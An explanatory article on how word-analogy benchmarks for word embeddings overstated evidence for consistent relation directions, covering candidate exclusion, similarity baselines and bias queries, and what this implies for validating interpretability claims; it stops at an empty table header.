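# What the collapse of word-embedding analogy benchmarks teaches about validating interpretability claims

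## What was the word-analogy test taken to show?

The word-analogy test is a benchmark for word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language-processing systems use to represent words. Its questions have the form "man is to woman as king is to what?", and a program answers them by adding and subtracting the lists. Tomas Mikolov and his co-workers introduced the test in 2013, and for some years researchers took high scores as evidence that embeddings store relations between words in an orderly geometric form. Later studies found that much of the score had other causes, although a weaker version of the geometric claim held up in better tests. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks represent and compute internally, still face the problem of deciding when a measurement supports a claim.

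### Word embeddings and offsets

A word embedding is a vector (a list of numbers) that a program learns from the contexts in which a word occurs. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) describes one way to learn these vectors, called Skip-gram. The program moves through a large body of text and adjusts each word's vector to better predict the words nearby, so words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The program receives no definitions and no list of which words form pairs.

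The usual measure of similarity between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top line is the dot product, which multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line divides by the vectors' lengths, so only their direction affects the result. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In the sample output for Google's *word2vec*, a program for learning such vectors, the closest words to "france" are "spain", with a cosine of 0.68, and "belgium", with 0.67.

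An invented example with three numbers per word is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the numbers record how strongly a word goes with masculine, feminine and royal contexts:

| Word | Masculine | Feminine | Royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| woman | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| king | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| queen | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The difference between the vectors of two related words is their offset. Here woman − man is (−3, 3, 0) and queen − king is (−3, 4, 0), which are nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.99. Adding the first offset to king gives (1, 4, 4). No word has exactly this vector, but its cosine with queen is 0.99, compared with 0.72 for girl, at (1, 5, 0), and 0.68 for prince, at (4, 1, 3), so the answer is queen. Real embeddings usually have hundreds of numbers per word, and the individual numbers aren't labeled this way.

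Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, write an analogy as a : a\* :: b : b\*, where b\* is the answer sought. In that notation the offset method, which they call 3CosAdd, picks

b\* = the word x with the highest cos(x, b + a\* − a)

where x ranges over the whole vocabulary apart from the question's own three words. They also point out that, if every word vector has length one, the same word wins under a different formula:

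cos(x, b) + cos(x, a\*) − cos(x, a)

This holds because the dot product can be taken term by term, and the length of b + a\* − a is the same for every candidate. The method therefore searches for a word that is similar to b and a\* but unlike a. Levy and Goldberg show how this search can fail. For London : England :: Baghdad : ?, the method returns Mosul, an Iraqi city, instead of Iraq. Iraq is slightly closer to England than Mosul is (0.153 against 0.130), but Mosul is much closer to Baghdad (0.755 against 0.631), and this larger difference determines the answer.

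### The test and its scores

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) introduced the offset method in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, using vectors from a recurrent neural network language model, which processes text one word at a time. They tested it on 8,000 grammar questions, such as good : best :: smart : smartest. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) reprint the results in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*. Accuracy was 39.6% with the best network vectors and 16.5% with the best vectors from latent semantic analysis, an older technique based on word counts. Guessing would get a small fraction of one percent right.

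In the same year, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) published a larger set of questions in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, which became known as the Google analogy test set. It has 19,544 questions on 14 relations, of which five are semantic (8,869 questions) and nine are syntactic (10,675). The team wrote a list of word pairs for each relation by hand, then joined the pairs into questions. A list of 68 American cities and their states produced about 2,500 questions. The counts below, from Linzen (2016), *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, are very uneven.

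| Relation | Example pair | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| *Semantic* | | |
| Common capital cities | Athens : Greece | 506 |
| All capital cities | Astana : Kazakhstan | 4,524 |
| Currencies | Angola : kwanza | 866 |
| Cities and their states | Chicago : Illinois | 2,467 |
| Man and woman | brother : sister | 506 |
| *Syntactic* | | |
| Adjective to adverb | apparent : apparently | 992 |
| Opposites | possibly : impossibly | 812 |
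| Comparatives | great : greater | 1,332 |
| Superlatives | easy : easiest | 1,122 |
| Present participles | think : thinking | 1,056 |
| Nationality adjectives | Switzerland : Swiss | 1,599 |
| Past tense | walking : walked | 1,560 |
| Plural nouns | mouse : mice | 1,332 |
| Third-person verbs | work : works | 870 |

Only the exact word on the list counts as correct, so a synonym counts as a mistake. Embeddings that other groups had published before 2013 scored between about 2% and 12% overall, and Mikolov's own earlier network vectors scored 24.6%. The best Skip-gram vectors in the paper, with 1,000 numbers per word and six billion words of training text, scored 65.6%.

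Scores kept rising for the next few years. The *word2vec* documentation gives best results above 70%. *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) reported 75.0% for a new kind of embedding fitted to counts of how often words occur together, with 81.9% on the semantic questions and 69.3% on the syntactic ones. In *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning* (Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka, 2016), GloVe scored 79.6% and Skip-gram 75.1% after both were trained on the same text.

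By then the test was a standard benchmark. The Association for Computational Linguistics hosted a public table of results, *Google analogy test set (State of the art)*, and Drozd and colleagues counted analogies among the most popular ways to evaluate an embedding. Convenience must have helped, since a researcher could score an embedding without first building a translation or search system around it.

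### Three claims resting on one score

Researchers used this single accuracy figure to support three claims, which are easy to run together and which need different evidence.

One claim is that the embedding is good, meaning useful for other tasks. Mikolov and colleagues offered the test set as a measure of the quality of word vectors, and wrote that they believed usefulness in some applications should rise with accuracy on it. Results in the GloVe paper give a reason to be careful with that expectation. Pennington and colleagues also tried various embeddings on named-entity recognition, which means picking out the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Vectors from a method called Hellinger PCA had scored 10.8% on the analogy test, while GloVe vectors of the same size, trained on a similar amount of text, scored 60.3%. Yet on the main name-recognition test, Hellinger PCA scored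 88.7 and GloVe 88.3. GloVe was ahead on two further test sets, by 1.2 and 1.5 points. The comparison is loose because the name-recognition runs used shorter vectors, but methods that differed by about fifty points on analogies differed by at most 1.5 points on name recognition.

The test was also taken to show that the embedding contains the relation, meaning that its numbers encode, in some form, which capital belongs to which country. The Skip-gram paper illustrated this with a plot of countries and their capitals, noting that the training had included no supervised information about what a capital city is.

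The boldest claim is that the embedding stores a relation as a consistent direction, so that roughly the same offset leads from any country to its capital. The Skip-gram paper described many of the patterns in its vectors as "linear translations". Pennington and colleagues wrote that the vector space should encode the analogy as the equation king − queen = man − woman, and they cited their 75% score on the test as evidence of "meaningful substructure". Linzen wrote in 2016 that people commonly took success on the test to indicate that the space represents systematic relations as consistent offsets. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, treated this as a long-standing claim about such models.

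If the direction claim is true of a relation, so is the content claim, but Drozd and colleagues found that the content claim can be true without the direction claim. They built an embedding by compressing a large table of word co-occurrences, and the offset method answered 58.1% of the Google questions correctly from it. Another method, which learned each relation from many example pairs instead of one, answered 74.6% correctly from the same vectors. The embedding therefore contained some information that a single offset could not recover. Rogers and colleagues take this to refute one of the benchmark's assumptions, that the offset method's score reflects how far an embedding encodes linguistic relations.

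The direction claim is an interpretability claim, meaning that it describes what a model represents or computes internally rather than what it outputs. It is also potentially the most useful claim, because if a relation is a direction, a researcher can find it by subtraction, measure it in new words and change it by addition.

A score supports a claim only if it would have been lower had the claim been false. An accuracy of 75% on the analogy test should therefore be compared with the accuracy a method could reach without consistent offsets. Guessing is too low a baseline, because a method can score far above its near-zero accuracy without them. A score of 75% would be strong evidence for consistent offsets if the score without them were 5%, but weak evidence if it were 70%.

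Researchers commonly use a baseline or a null model to estimate what an embedding would score if the direction claim were false. A baseline is a simpler method that doesn't use the claimed structure, such as one that ignores the offset. Its score shows how much of a result depends on that structure. A null model is a system that researchers build without that structure, such as a network with random weights, so that they can run the same analysis on it. The early analogy papers mostly compared embeddings with one another, which is a reasonable way to rank them but doesn't provide this estimate.

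### Later tools for looking inside models

The modern form of the direction claim is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent some or all features as directions in activation space. (Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input, and a feature here is any property or concept of that input.) In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) think the 2013 analogy results probably helped make the idea prominent. They counted 11 new papers using the term in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Current claims about the inside of a model rest largely on four kinds of tool.

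A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's internal activations. If the probe is accurate, they conclude that the model represents the property. For example, a probe can recover the board position from a network trained to predict moves in the game Othello.

Feature attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. A high score for the word "dull" in a film review is a claim that the model's output depended on that word.

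A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large dictionary. Researchers describe a latent by examining the inputs on which it is active. For example, Templeton and colleagues reported a "Golden Gate Bridge" latent in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024.

In an intervention, researchers change a model's internal activations and observe how its output changes. When Templeton and colleagues turned up the Golden Gate Bridge latent, the model's text shifted towards the bridge, which is evidence that the latent affects the model's output.

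Lee and colleagues separate two claims that this literature often mixes. The first is that a feature is linearly decodable, meaning that an observer can read it off the activations with a linear formula. The second is that the model uses that representation to produce its output. A probe can support only the first claim, while interventions are meant to test the second. Lee and colleagues argue that either claim is testable only once its author specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. The statement "Language models store relations as directions" does not specify any of these precisely, and neither did the usual reading of the analogy score.

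## What happens if the question's own words may be answers?

The offset method leaves out a, a\* and b when it searches for the word closest to b + a\* − a. Removing some possible answers before scoring a method is called candidate exclusion. When several researchers reran the test without it, the offset method's accuracy on the Google test set fell every time, in some cases from above 70% to about 20%.

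### How the exclusion works

In a 2013 paper, Mikolov and colleagues described their search for the closest word and added in parentheses, "we discard the input question words during this search". But in the introduction to the same paper, they wrote without this qualification that King − Man + Woman gives a vector closest to that of Queen.

Most researchers then got the rule along with their software. The analogy function in Gensim, a Python library for word embeddings, ranks the vocabulary by cosine similarity to the combined vector, deletes the input words from the top of the list and returns what remains. The library's built-in analogy test calls this function by default, so it excludes the input words too. Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, found the same practice in every test suite she examined.

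Thormeyer (2021), in *How do I subtract and add vectors with gensim KeyedVectors?*, came across the rule by accident. Using vectors trained on Google News text, Thormeyer asked the analogy function for king − man + woman and got queen, with a cosine of 0.712. Thormeyer then did the arithmetic separately, asked for the word closest to the result, and got king, at 0.799. Gordon Mohr, a Gensim developer, explained that the analogy function disqualifies the input words. The other function receives only the finished vector, so it has no input words to remove. (The two cosines aren't exactly comparable, because the analogy function first scales every vector to length one.)

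In the previous section's invented three-number example, by contrast, king − man + woman has a cosine of 0.99 with queen and only 0.73 with king, so queen is the answer whether or not the question's own words are excluded. A reader who took the textbook picture literally would expect the same of a real embedding.

Many readers probably did take it literally. Huber (2019) wrote in a blog post that many courses and tutorials presented the king and queen example without mentioning the exclusion. In *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020) believed that the exclusion was not widely known in the field, and the response to a first version of their paper confirmed this for them.

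### Scores without the exclusion

Linzen tested Skip-gram vectors trained on web pages and Wikipedia on the Google questions. When the question's own words were excluded as answers, the offset method got about 60% right. When they were allowed, the closest word was b in 93% of cases, a\* in 5%, and never a, so the method would usually answer great : greater :: tough : ? with "tough". All other words in the vocabulary, including the right answer, together made up the remaining 2% or so.

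Schluter used GloVe vectors of three sizes, which their developers had trained on six billion words of Wikipedia and news text. Nissim and colleagues used the Google News vectors and tested three methods, including the offset method, 3CosAdd. Another was 3CosMul, a variant from Levy and Goldberg that multiplies and divides the cosines instead of adding and subtracting them:

b\* = the word x with the highest cos(x, b) · cos(x, a\*) / (cos(x, a) + 0.001)

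The small constant prevents division by zero. Levy and Goldberg designed the variant to stop one large term from determining the answer, as the closeness of Mosul to Baghdad did in their example. The third method was a 2016 formula from Bolukbasi and colleagues, explained below. Its accuracy rose from 4% to 11%, but Nissim and colleagues had also lifted other restrictions on it, and its designers did not intend it for questions with one right answer, so the table leaves it out. The question-by-question accuracies come from an earlier version of the paper, *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019).

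All the results below are for the Google test set, in percent.

| Study | Embedding | Method | With exclusion | Without exclusion | Share of correct answers that needed the exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linzen | Skip-gram | 3CosAdd | 60 | about 2 at most | about 97 or more |
| Schluter | GloVe, 50 numbers per word | 3CosAdd | 46.24 | 30.43 | 34 |
| Schluter | GloVe, 100 numbers | 3CosAdd | 63.19 | 33.47 | 47 |
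| Schluter | GloVe, 300 numbers | 3CosAdd | 71.85 | 19.42 | 73 |
| Nissim and colleagues | Google News | 3CosAdd | 74 | 21 | 72 |
| Nissim and colleagues | Google News | 3CosMul | 75 | 47 | 37 |

The last column follows from the two before it. On the Google set, the right answer is never one of the question's own words, so lifting the exclusion can make a right answer wrong but can't make a wrong answer right. For the largest GloVe vectors, the loss is 52.43 points out of 71.85, so 73% of the correct answers depended on the program having excluded a closer word.

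Because the embeddings differ in algorithm, training text and size, comparisons within a study are more informative than comparisons between studies. Schluter's GloVe vectors did better the larger they were with the exclusion, but the largest did worst without it. The same thing happened on the 8,000 grammar questions from Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, where the largest vectors fell from 61.64% to 11.85% and ended up behind both smaller sizes. So the exclusion affected even the modest use of the test to rank embeddings against one another. It also hid a difference between the methods 3CosAdd and 3CosMul, which were one point apart with the exclusion and 26 points apart without it. Averaging over the 14 relations instead of all the questions changes little, with 3CosAdd falling from 71% to 21% and 3CosMul from 73% to 45%.

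Test suites also usually scale all word vectors to length one, which made the drop larger. When Schluter kept the original lengths, the largest GloVe vectors scored 65.32% with the question's own words excluded as answers and 25.94% with them allowed, a loss of 39 points instead of 52.

The studies mostly agree about which of the question's words the program returns. When Schluter's program returned one of them, 99% of the time it was b, the partner of the right answer. Rogers and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has about 98,000 questions on 40 relations. They also found that b was the usual answer, while the right answer was about as rare as a. Nissim and colleagues, however, report that the program mostly returned the question's second word, a\*, and give the example man : king :: woman : king. Word order may explain part of the disagreement,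 because man : king :: woman : ? and man : woman :: king : ? lead to the same sum, king − man + woman, but a\* and b change places.

Not every method needs to exclude the question's words. Rogers and colleagues also tested the method from Drozd and colleagues that learns a relation from many example pairs. For king, it looks for a word close to king that also belongs to the class of words for women. On BATS, it did just as well without the exclusion, presumably because king doesn't belong to that class. So the need for the exclusion is at least partly a fault of the offset method.

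### Man is to doctor as woman is to X

Researchers also used analogies to look for social bias in embeddings. Bolukbasi and colleagues put one in the title of a 2016 paper, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, and "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" became another standard example. Nissim and colleagues reran such queries on the Google News vectors. The offset method and 3CosMul both gave the answers below.

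| Query | With exclusion | Without exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor :: woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor :: she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer :: woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

Suppose an embedding had no gender bias in its vector for "doctor". The natural answer to the first query would then be "doctor", but the standard code excludes that word and returns the next candidate. Because the code does this whether or not the embedding is biased, an answer other than "doctor" is no evidence of bias. Nissim and colleagues conclude that it isn't fair to call an embedding biased for failing to return a word the code doesn't allow.

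The next word may still be evidence of bias, since "nurse" is a more stereotyped answer than "surgeon", but only if the researcher decided beforehand what an unbiased embedding would return with "doctor" excluded. The people who ran these queries usually hadn't. The relation in the query is also unclear. In the earlier version of their paper, Nissim and colleagues note that the top ten answers for "woman" included gynecologist, obstetrician and midwife, whose patients are women. The embedding may have been reflecting whom these professions treat rather than who works in them.

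The answers returned when the question's words are allowed are not evidence of fairness either. Nissim and colleagues call them "arguably less biased", but Linzen's figures suggest they arise because the unrestricted method returns one of the question's words for almost any question. We would therefore expect "doctor" from a biased embedding too. Nissim and colleagues themselves hold that embeddings contain human biases, and they argue that analogies are a poor way to measure them.

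The formula from Bolukbasi and colleagues has the same limitation, though no line of code enforces it. Given "man" and "woman", the formula selects other pairs of words that lie within a set distance of each other and whose difference points in the same direction as the difference between "man" and "woman". The difference between "doctor" and "doctor" is zero and has no direction, so that pair scores zero and ranks last.

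The search also excluded all but the 50,000 most frequent words. In the Google News vocabulary, "gynecologist" ranks 51,839th and "computer programmer" 57,255th, so neither could be an answer. When Nissim and colleagues varied the limit using the same vectors, the formula's answer to man : doctor :: woman : ? was "nurse" with 10,000 words, "midwife" with 50,000 and "gynecologist" with 100,000.

### Questions whose right answer the rule removes

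In some questions the exclusion removes the correct answer. Rogers and colleagues give the example snow : white :: sugar : ?, whose answer, "white", is already in the question. An embedding could place the landing point exactly on "white" and still be marked wrong.

The problem showed up as an unexpected drop in accuracy. The offset method generally did better the more similar a\* and b\* were, but it did worse when their cosine similarity reached 0.9 or more. In some of those questions, a\* and b\* were the same word, so excluding the question's own words ruled out the correct answer. In BATS, this affects the relations between countries and languages, things and colors, animals and their young, and animals and their shelters.

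Nissim and colleagues add cases where the answer is spelled the same as a word in the question. Most embeddings have one vector per spelling, so the present and past tense of "split" share a vector, as do Singapore the country and Singapore the city. Other relations repeat a word, as in cat : animal :: dog : animal. The Google set has no such cases because each of its questions has four different words. Excluding the question's words from the possible answers can therefore only raise a score on that set, though it can also lower one on a broader set.

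### The case for the exclusion

The rule against answering with the question's own words has a reasonable defense. A person asked "man is to woman as king is to what?" will not answer "king", because the form of the question implies a new word. Linzen grants that anyone with a reasonable understanding of the task would probably exclude the three given words. But he argues that when a programmer builds such a rule into the solver, the solver's success becomes doubtful evidence about the geometry of the embedding.

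Whether this reply succeeds depends on what the score is supposed to show. If the goal is a program that solves analogies, excluding the question's words is good engineering, and the score should be reported with that rule in place. But the claim that embeddings store relations as consistent directions is about the vectors alone, and it was the programmer who specified that the answer must be a new word. Whatever that rule adds to the score is therefore not evidence for the claim.

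With the question's three words excluded, the best vectors still rank the right answer first in more than 70% of questions, which chance can't explain because the remaining vocabulary is very large. But this result supports a weaker claim than the one people usually drew from it. The textbook equation implies that adding the offset to king gives a point whose nearest word is queen. In most of these embeddings, the sum is usually closer to king or another word in the question, and queen is at best the nearest of the remaining words. Queen could rank first among those because the offset points towards it, or because it was already close to king.

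The scores without the exclusion are also an imperfect measure of the direction claim. Fournier and colleagues point out that offsets can share a direction to a meaningful degree and still be too dissimilar for b\* to rank above b. A score of 20% therefore doesn't show that the directions are missing.

### When an exclusion is legitimate

An exclusion is legitimate if the researcher states it along with the result and applies it to the baselines too. Linzen's baselines meet the second condition. One of them ignores the offset and returns the word closest to b, excluding a, a\* and b. Without the exclusion, this baseline would always return b and score zero on the Google set. A researcher who compared that zero with the offset method's usual 60% or 70% would credit the offset with the exclusion's contribution. If both methods use the same exclusion, any difference in their scores must come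 from the offset.

A full statement of the exclusion describes the whole pool of possible answers and any questions the program drops. By default, Gensim's analogy test skips every question that contains a word outside the first 300,000 in the vocabulary. Schluter kept questions with unknown words and gave those words an average vector. The same embedding can get different scores under these two policies, and a reader who sees only the accuracy can't tell which policy the researcher used.

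The same choices come up when researchers apply the Google questions to language models. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested the arithmetic on the internal activations of Llama-2-7b. They left the question's words in the pool, and for some relations the wrong answers were often one of those words. But they restricted the pool to words that occur in the relation under test. For common capitals, the 506 Google questions come from 23 pairs, so the pool has about 46 words, compared with up to a million in the original test. Accuracy was 80% after a transformation meant to isolate word meaning and 47% on the raw activations. These two scores can be compared fairly because both versions searched the same pool, and the team also plotted the accuracy of guessing. The 80% can't be compared fairly with the 75% that GloVe reached in 2014, because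 GloVe's pool was much larger.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to check for the influence of the question's words without removing them from the possible answers. A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in ordinary text. The researchers combined the vectors of words from the Google set and counted how often the resulting description mentioned the right answer. They separately counted the descriptions that also mentioned a\* or b, the two words whose vectors they had added. If the system reached the answer only by describing b and then moving on to a related word, right answers should be more common in descriptions that mention b. At one of the text positions they examined, most of the models showed this pattern, and their descriptions rarely named the right answer. The exception was Llama-3.3-70B, where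 95.3% of the descriptions that mentioned neither word still named the right answer.

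## How much of the score came from word similarity?

A program that can't answer with the question's own words may still find the right answer without a consistent offset. The two words in a test pair, b and b\*, often have very similar vectors, so once b is excluded, the nearest remaining word may be b\*. Within-pair similarity is how close b and b\* are, regardless of how the words are related. In the tests below, methods that used similarity without adding the offset got between 24% and 31% of the Google questions right on average, compared with 60% for the offset method.

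### Baselines that don't add the offset

Linzen compared the offset method with three baselines. Each uses the same exclusion as the offset method.

| Baseline | Returns the word x with the highest | Difference from the offset method |
|---|---|---|
| ONLY-B | cos(x, b) | Ignores a and a\* |
| IGNORE-A | cos(x, a\* + b) | Ignores a |
| ADD-OPPOSITE | cos(x, b − (a\* − a)) | Subtracts the offset instead of adding it |

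For banana : bananas :: dog : ?, ONLY-B returns the nearest neighbor of "dog", which is likely to be "dogs". Finley, Farmer and Pakhomov (2017) report in *What Analogies Reveal about Word Vectors and their Compositionality* that "dog" and "dogs" were each other's nearest neighbors in the vectors they trained on Wikipedia. In Linzen's test, ONLY-B answered 70% of the plural questions correctly, and Rogers and colleagues note that the offset method improved on this by only about 10 points.

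The ADD-OPPOSITE baseline reverses the direction used to solve the analogy. If embeddings had a direction for plurals, this baseline would move from "dog" away from "dogs", yet it got 45% of the plural questions right. So a high score on plurals mostly shows that plural nouns lie close to their singulars, and is weak evidence for a plural direction.

IGNORE-A uses a\* as a clue to what kind of word the answer should be. For Athens : Greece :: Oslo : ?, it selects a word similar to both Greece and Oslo. Norway fits because it is a country and shares many contexts with Oslo. This baseline did better than ONLY-B on ten of the 14 relations. The offset method beat every baseline on every relation, but the margins varied widely. The baselines did poorly on superlatives, so the offset must have contributed a good deal there.

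Subtracting a baseline can also change which embedding looks best. Linzen trained three sets of Skip-gram vectors that differed only in the context window, which is the number of words the program considers on either side of a given word. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The baseline scores are calculated from the offset method's score and the margins he published.

| Context window | Offset method | IGNORE-A | ONLY-B | Margin over IGNORE-A | Margin over ONLY-B |
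|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 53 | 12 | 11 | 41 | 42 |
| 5 words | 60 | 31 | 24 | 29 | 36 |
| 10 words | 58 | 32 | 25 | 26 | 33 |

The five-word window has the highest raw score. The two-word window has the lowest raw score but the largest margin. Linzen concludes that the vectors with the weakest overall performance show the most evidence for consistent offsets.

A margin is a crude correction, though, because a method with a high baseline has less room to improve. The two-word vectors gained 41 of the 88 points available above IGNORE-A (47%), while the five-word vectors gained 29 of 69 (42%), so the two-word vectors still rank higher. Against ONLY-B, both gained 47% of the available points. It is safer to conclude that the raw score's ranking was unreliable than that the two-word vectors are clearly better.

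### The same comparison on more relations and newer models

Finley and colleagues subtracted a similarity baseline's score from the offset method's score on 147 relations, using 152,251 questions from the Google set, BATS and two other sets. They measured reciprocal rank rather than accuracy, giving 1 if the right answer came first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on. Their baseline ranks the vocabulary by similarity to b and again by similarity to a\*, then keeps whichever ranking puts the right answer higher. That choice requires the right answer, which a real program wouldn't have, so the baseline is generous and the gains over it are conservative.

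The offset method scored 0.165 higher than the baseline on average. The gain was 0.420 for relations involving named people and places, 0.345 for inflections such as plurals and past tenses, and 0.106 for words formed with prefixes and suffixes. Relations of meaning between ordinary words showed no gain on average. In the Google set, the baseline scored 0.711 on plurals, compared with 0.841 for the offset method, but only 0.200 on common capitals, compared with 0.950.

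Some of the gain on capitals may come from combining a\* and b rather than from the offset. The baseline uses only one of the two words, while IGNORE-A combines them. Linzen found that IGNORE-A reproduced much more of the offset method's accuracy on common capitals with a ten-word window than with a two-word window, although the offset method itself scored about the same with both.

In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) ran a nearest-neighbor baseline on embeddings from language models. They fed single words into each model and used the numbers from its last layer as the word's vector. The baseline appears to be ONLY-B. The paper's one example takes the nearest neighbor of a different word in the question, but that neighbor would rarely be the right inflection of b. These are the accuracies on the BATS inflections, in percent.

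| Embedding | Offset method | Nearest neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 77.5 | 39.4 |
| GloVe | 72.0 | 32.4 |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | 76.1 | 27.6 |
| Google's PaLM 2 embedding | 74.3 | 27.0 |
| LLaMA 2 | 23.0 | 13.0 |
| LLaMA 3 | 7.9 | 10.0 |
| Mistral | 8.4 | 10.8 |
| OLMo | 9.4 | 11.6 |

Word2Vec had the highest raw score, but ada-002 had a larger margin over the baseline, 48.5 points against Word2Vec's 38.1. For LLaMA 3, Mistral and OLMo, the offset method did worse than the nearest neighbor on all four types of relation in BATS.

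This doesn't show that such models lack relation directions. They are language models from 2024 or earlier, and their makers didn't design the last layer to serve as a dictionary of single words. Almost all their scores are very low. Feucht and colleagues got much better results from an earlier Llama model by first transforming its activations, although they searched far fewer words.

### Reversing the question

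Linzen also reversed each question, so that Athens : Greece :: Oslo : ? became Greece : Athens :: Norway : ?, with Oslo as the answer. Reversing a question only changes the sign of the offset, so the score would stay the same if it depended only on how consistent the offsets are. Accuracy fell by 11 points on average, including drops from 90% to 53% on common capitals and from 69% to 17% on American cities and their states.

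Similarity can explain this because one word can be another's nearest neighbor without the reverse being true. Norway might be the closest word to Oslo, while the closest words to Norway are Sweden and Denmark. The data fit this explanation, since where reversal lowered the offset method's accuracy, it tended to lower ONLY-B's accuracy too, with a correlation of 0.72 across the 14 relations.

The large fall for American cities is harder to interpret. The list has 68 cities, so some states must appear more than once. A reversed question about one of those states has several correct answers, but the test accepts only one. The offsets also can't be perfectly consistent, because if Houston and Dallas had exactly the same offset to Texas, they would have the same vector. Linzen suggests that this many-to-one mapping caused the drop. Countries have one capital each, so the 37-point fall on common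 capitals is better evidence of a problem with the test.

### How similarity enters the score

Fournier and colleagues split the offset method's score into parts that show where similarity comes in. Write o_a = a\* − a for the offset of the example pair and o_b = b\* − b for the offset of the other pair, and suppose that every word vector has length one. Since the length of b + o_a doesn't affect the ranking, the score of a candidate x is simply the dot product (b + o_a) · x. For the right answer, this is

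(b + o_a) · b\* = b · b\* + o_a · b\*

Since b\* = b + o_b, the last term can be split again:

(b + o_a) · b\* = b · b\* + o_a · o_b + o_a · b

The term b · b\* is the within-pair similarity. The term o_a · o_b measures how well the two offsets agree, which is what researchers wanted to learn from the test. The term o_a · b is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect the ranking. When Fournier and colleagues measured these terms on BATS with the Google News vectors, the agreement between offsets was positive for every relation but almost always smaller than the within-pair similarity.

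The same algebra explains why the method usually returns b when b is allowed. The score of b itself is

(b + o_a) · b = 1 + o_a · b

so b\* beats b only if

o_a · o_b > 1 − b · b\*

In words, the agreement between the offsets has to make up for the difference between b\* and b. This condition becomes simpler when the two offsets have the same length. The squared length of o_b is 2 − 2(b · b\*), which is twice the right-hand side. The left-hand side is that squared length times the cosine of the angle between the offsets. Dividing both sides by the squared length leaves

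cos(o_a, o_b) > 0.5

The two offsets must therefore lie within 60 degrees of each other, which means a cosine of at least 0.5. Fournier and colleagues found a mean cosine between offsets of 0.295 for inflections, 0.198 for encyclopedic relations such as capitals, 0.156 for words formed with prefixes and suffixes, and 0.031 for relations such as synonyms and opposites. The highest mean for any type of relation in any of the six embeddings they tested was 0.357. Some pairs of offsets are more closely aligned than average, which is how the method can sometimes find b\* even when b is allowed as an answer.

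### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that b · b\* = 0.7, which makes o_b about 0.77 long, and that o_a has the same length. Suppose also that a rival, the next-closest word to b, has a similarity of 0.6 to b and neither gains nor loses from the offset. The table shows the three scores without the common term o_a · b.

| Candidate | Offsets agree as much as the average inflection (cosine 0.295) | Offsets unrelated (cosine 0) | Offset reversed (cosine −0.295) |
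|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| b\* | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Rival | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

For the analogy "a is to a\* as b is to b\*", the test adds the offset between a and a\* to b and picks the nearest word. If b is allowed as an answer, the test always picks it. If b is excluded, the test picks b\* when the offsets of the two pairs agree, but also when the offset has nothing to do with the relation, so counting right answers doesn't distinguish these two cases.

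An unrelated offset leads to a wrong answer only if a rival gains more from it than the 0.1 by which it trails b\*. For this rival, that would take a cosine of about 0.14 between o_a and the step from b to the rival. Real rivals can gain that much, for example by resembling a\*, so an unrelated offset can cause wrong answers in practice.

With the offset reversed, as in ADD-OPPOSITE, the rival scores higher than b\*. But if the closest rival had a similarity of only 0.5 to b, b\* would still score higher. ADD-OPPOSITE's 45% score on plurals suggests that many singular nouns have no close neighbor apart from their plural.

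### Are the offsets too short?

Researchers disagree about why the sum b + o_a usually stays closest to b. Rogers and colleagues think the offset is typically too small to move b to a different word. They suggest that subtracting a singular noun's vector from its plural's leaves a vector close to zero. Schluter likewise concludes that paired words are often so close together that their vectors cancel out when subtracted.

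Fournier and colleagues reply that short offsets can't be why the program returns b. The offsets have similar lengths, so if o_b is long enough to take b to b\*, o_a should be long enough too. They also found that o_a is about as long as b itself. They think the problem is that the offsets aren't parallel enough. Because the program returns b rather than an unrelated word, they infer that o_a moves b away from the whole vocabulary.

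The algebra supports them, because the length of the offsets drops out of the condition when both offsets have the same length. Figures that Rogers and colleagues published also support them. When word vectors have length one, the offset between two words is longer than the vectors themselves whenever the pair's similarity is below 0.5. By their counts, the similarity is below 0.5 for more than 60% of the BATS questions with GloVe and just over half with the Google News vectors.

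Short offsets do matter once b is excluded. If b · b\* = 0.9, the squared length of the offset is 0.2, and a cosine of 0.295 between the offsets adds only 0.06 to b\*'s score. For pairs this close, the offset has little effect on the score, whether it is good or bad. The "too short" explanation therefore fits the high baseline scores on plurals better than the failures when b is allowed as an answer.

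### Accuracy rises with similarity

Rogers and colleagues grouped the BATS questions by the similarity between b and b\* and measured the offset method's percentage accuracy in each group, excluding the question's own words as possible answers.

| Similarity of b and b\* | GloVe | Google News vectors |
|---|---|---|
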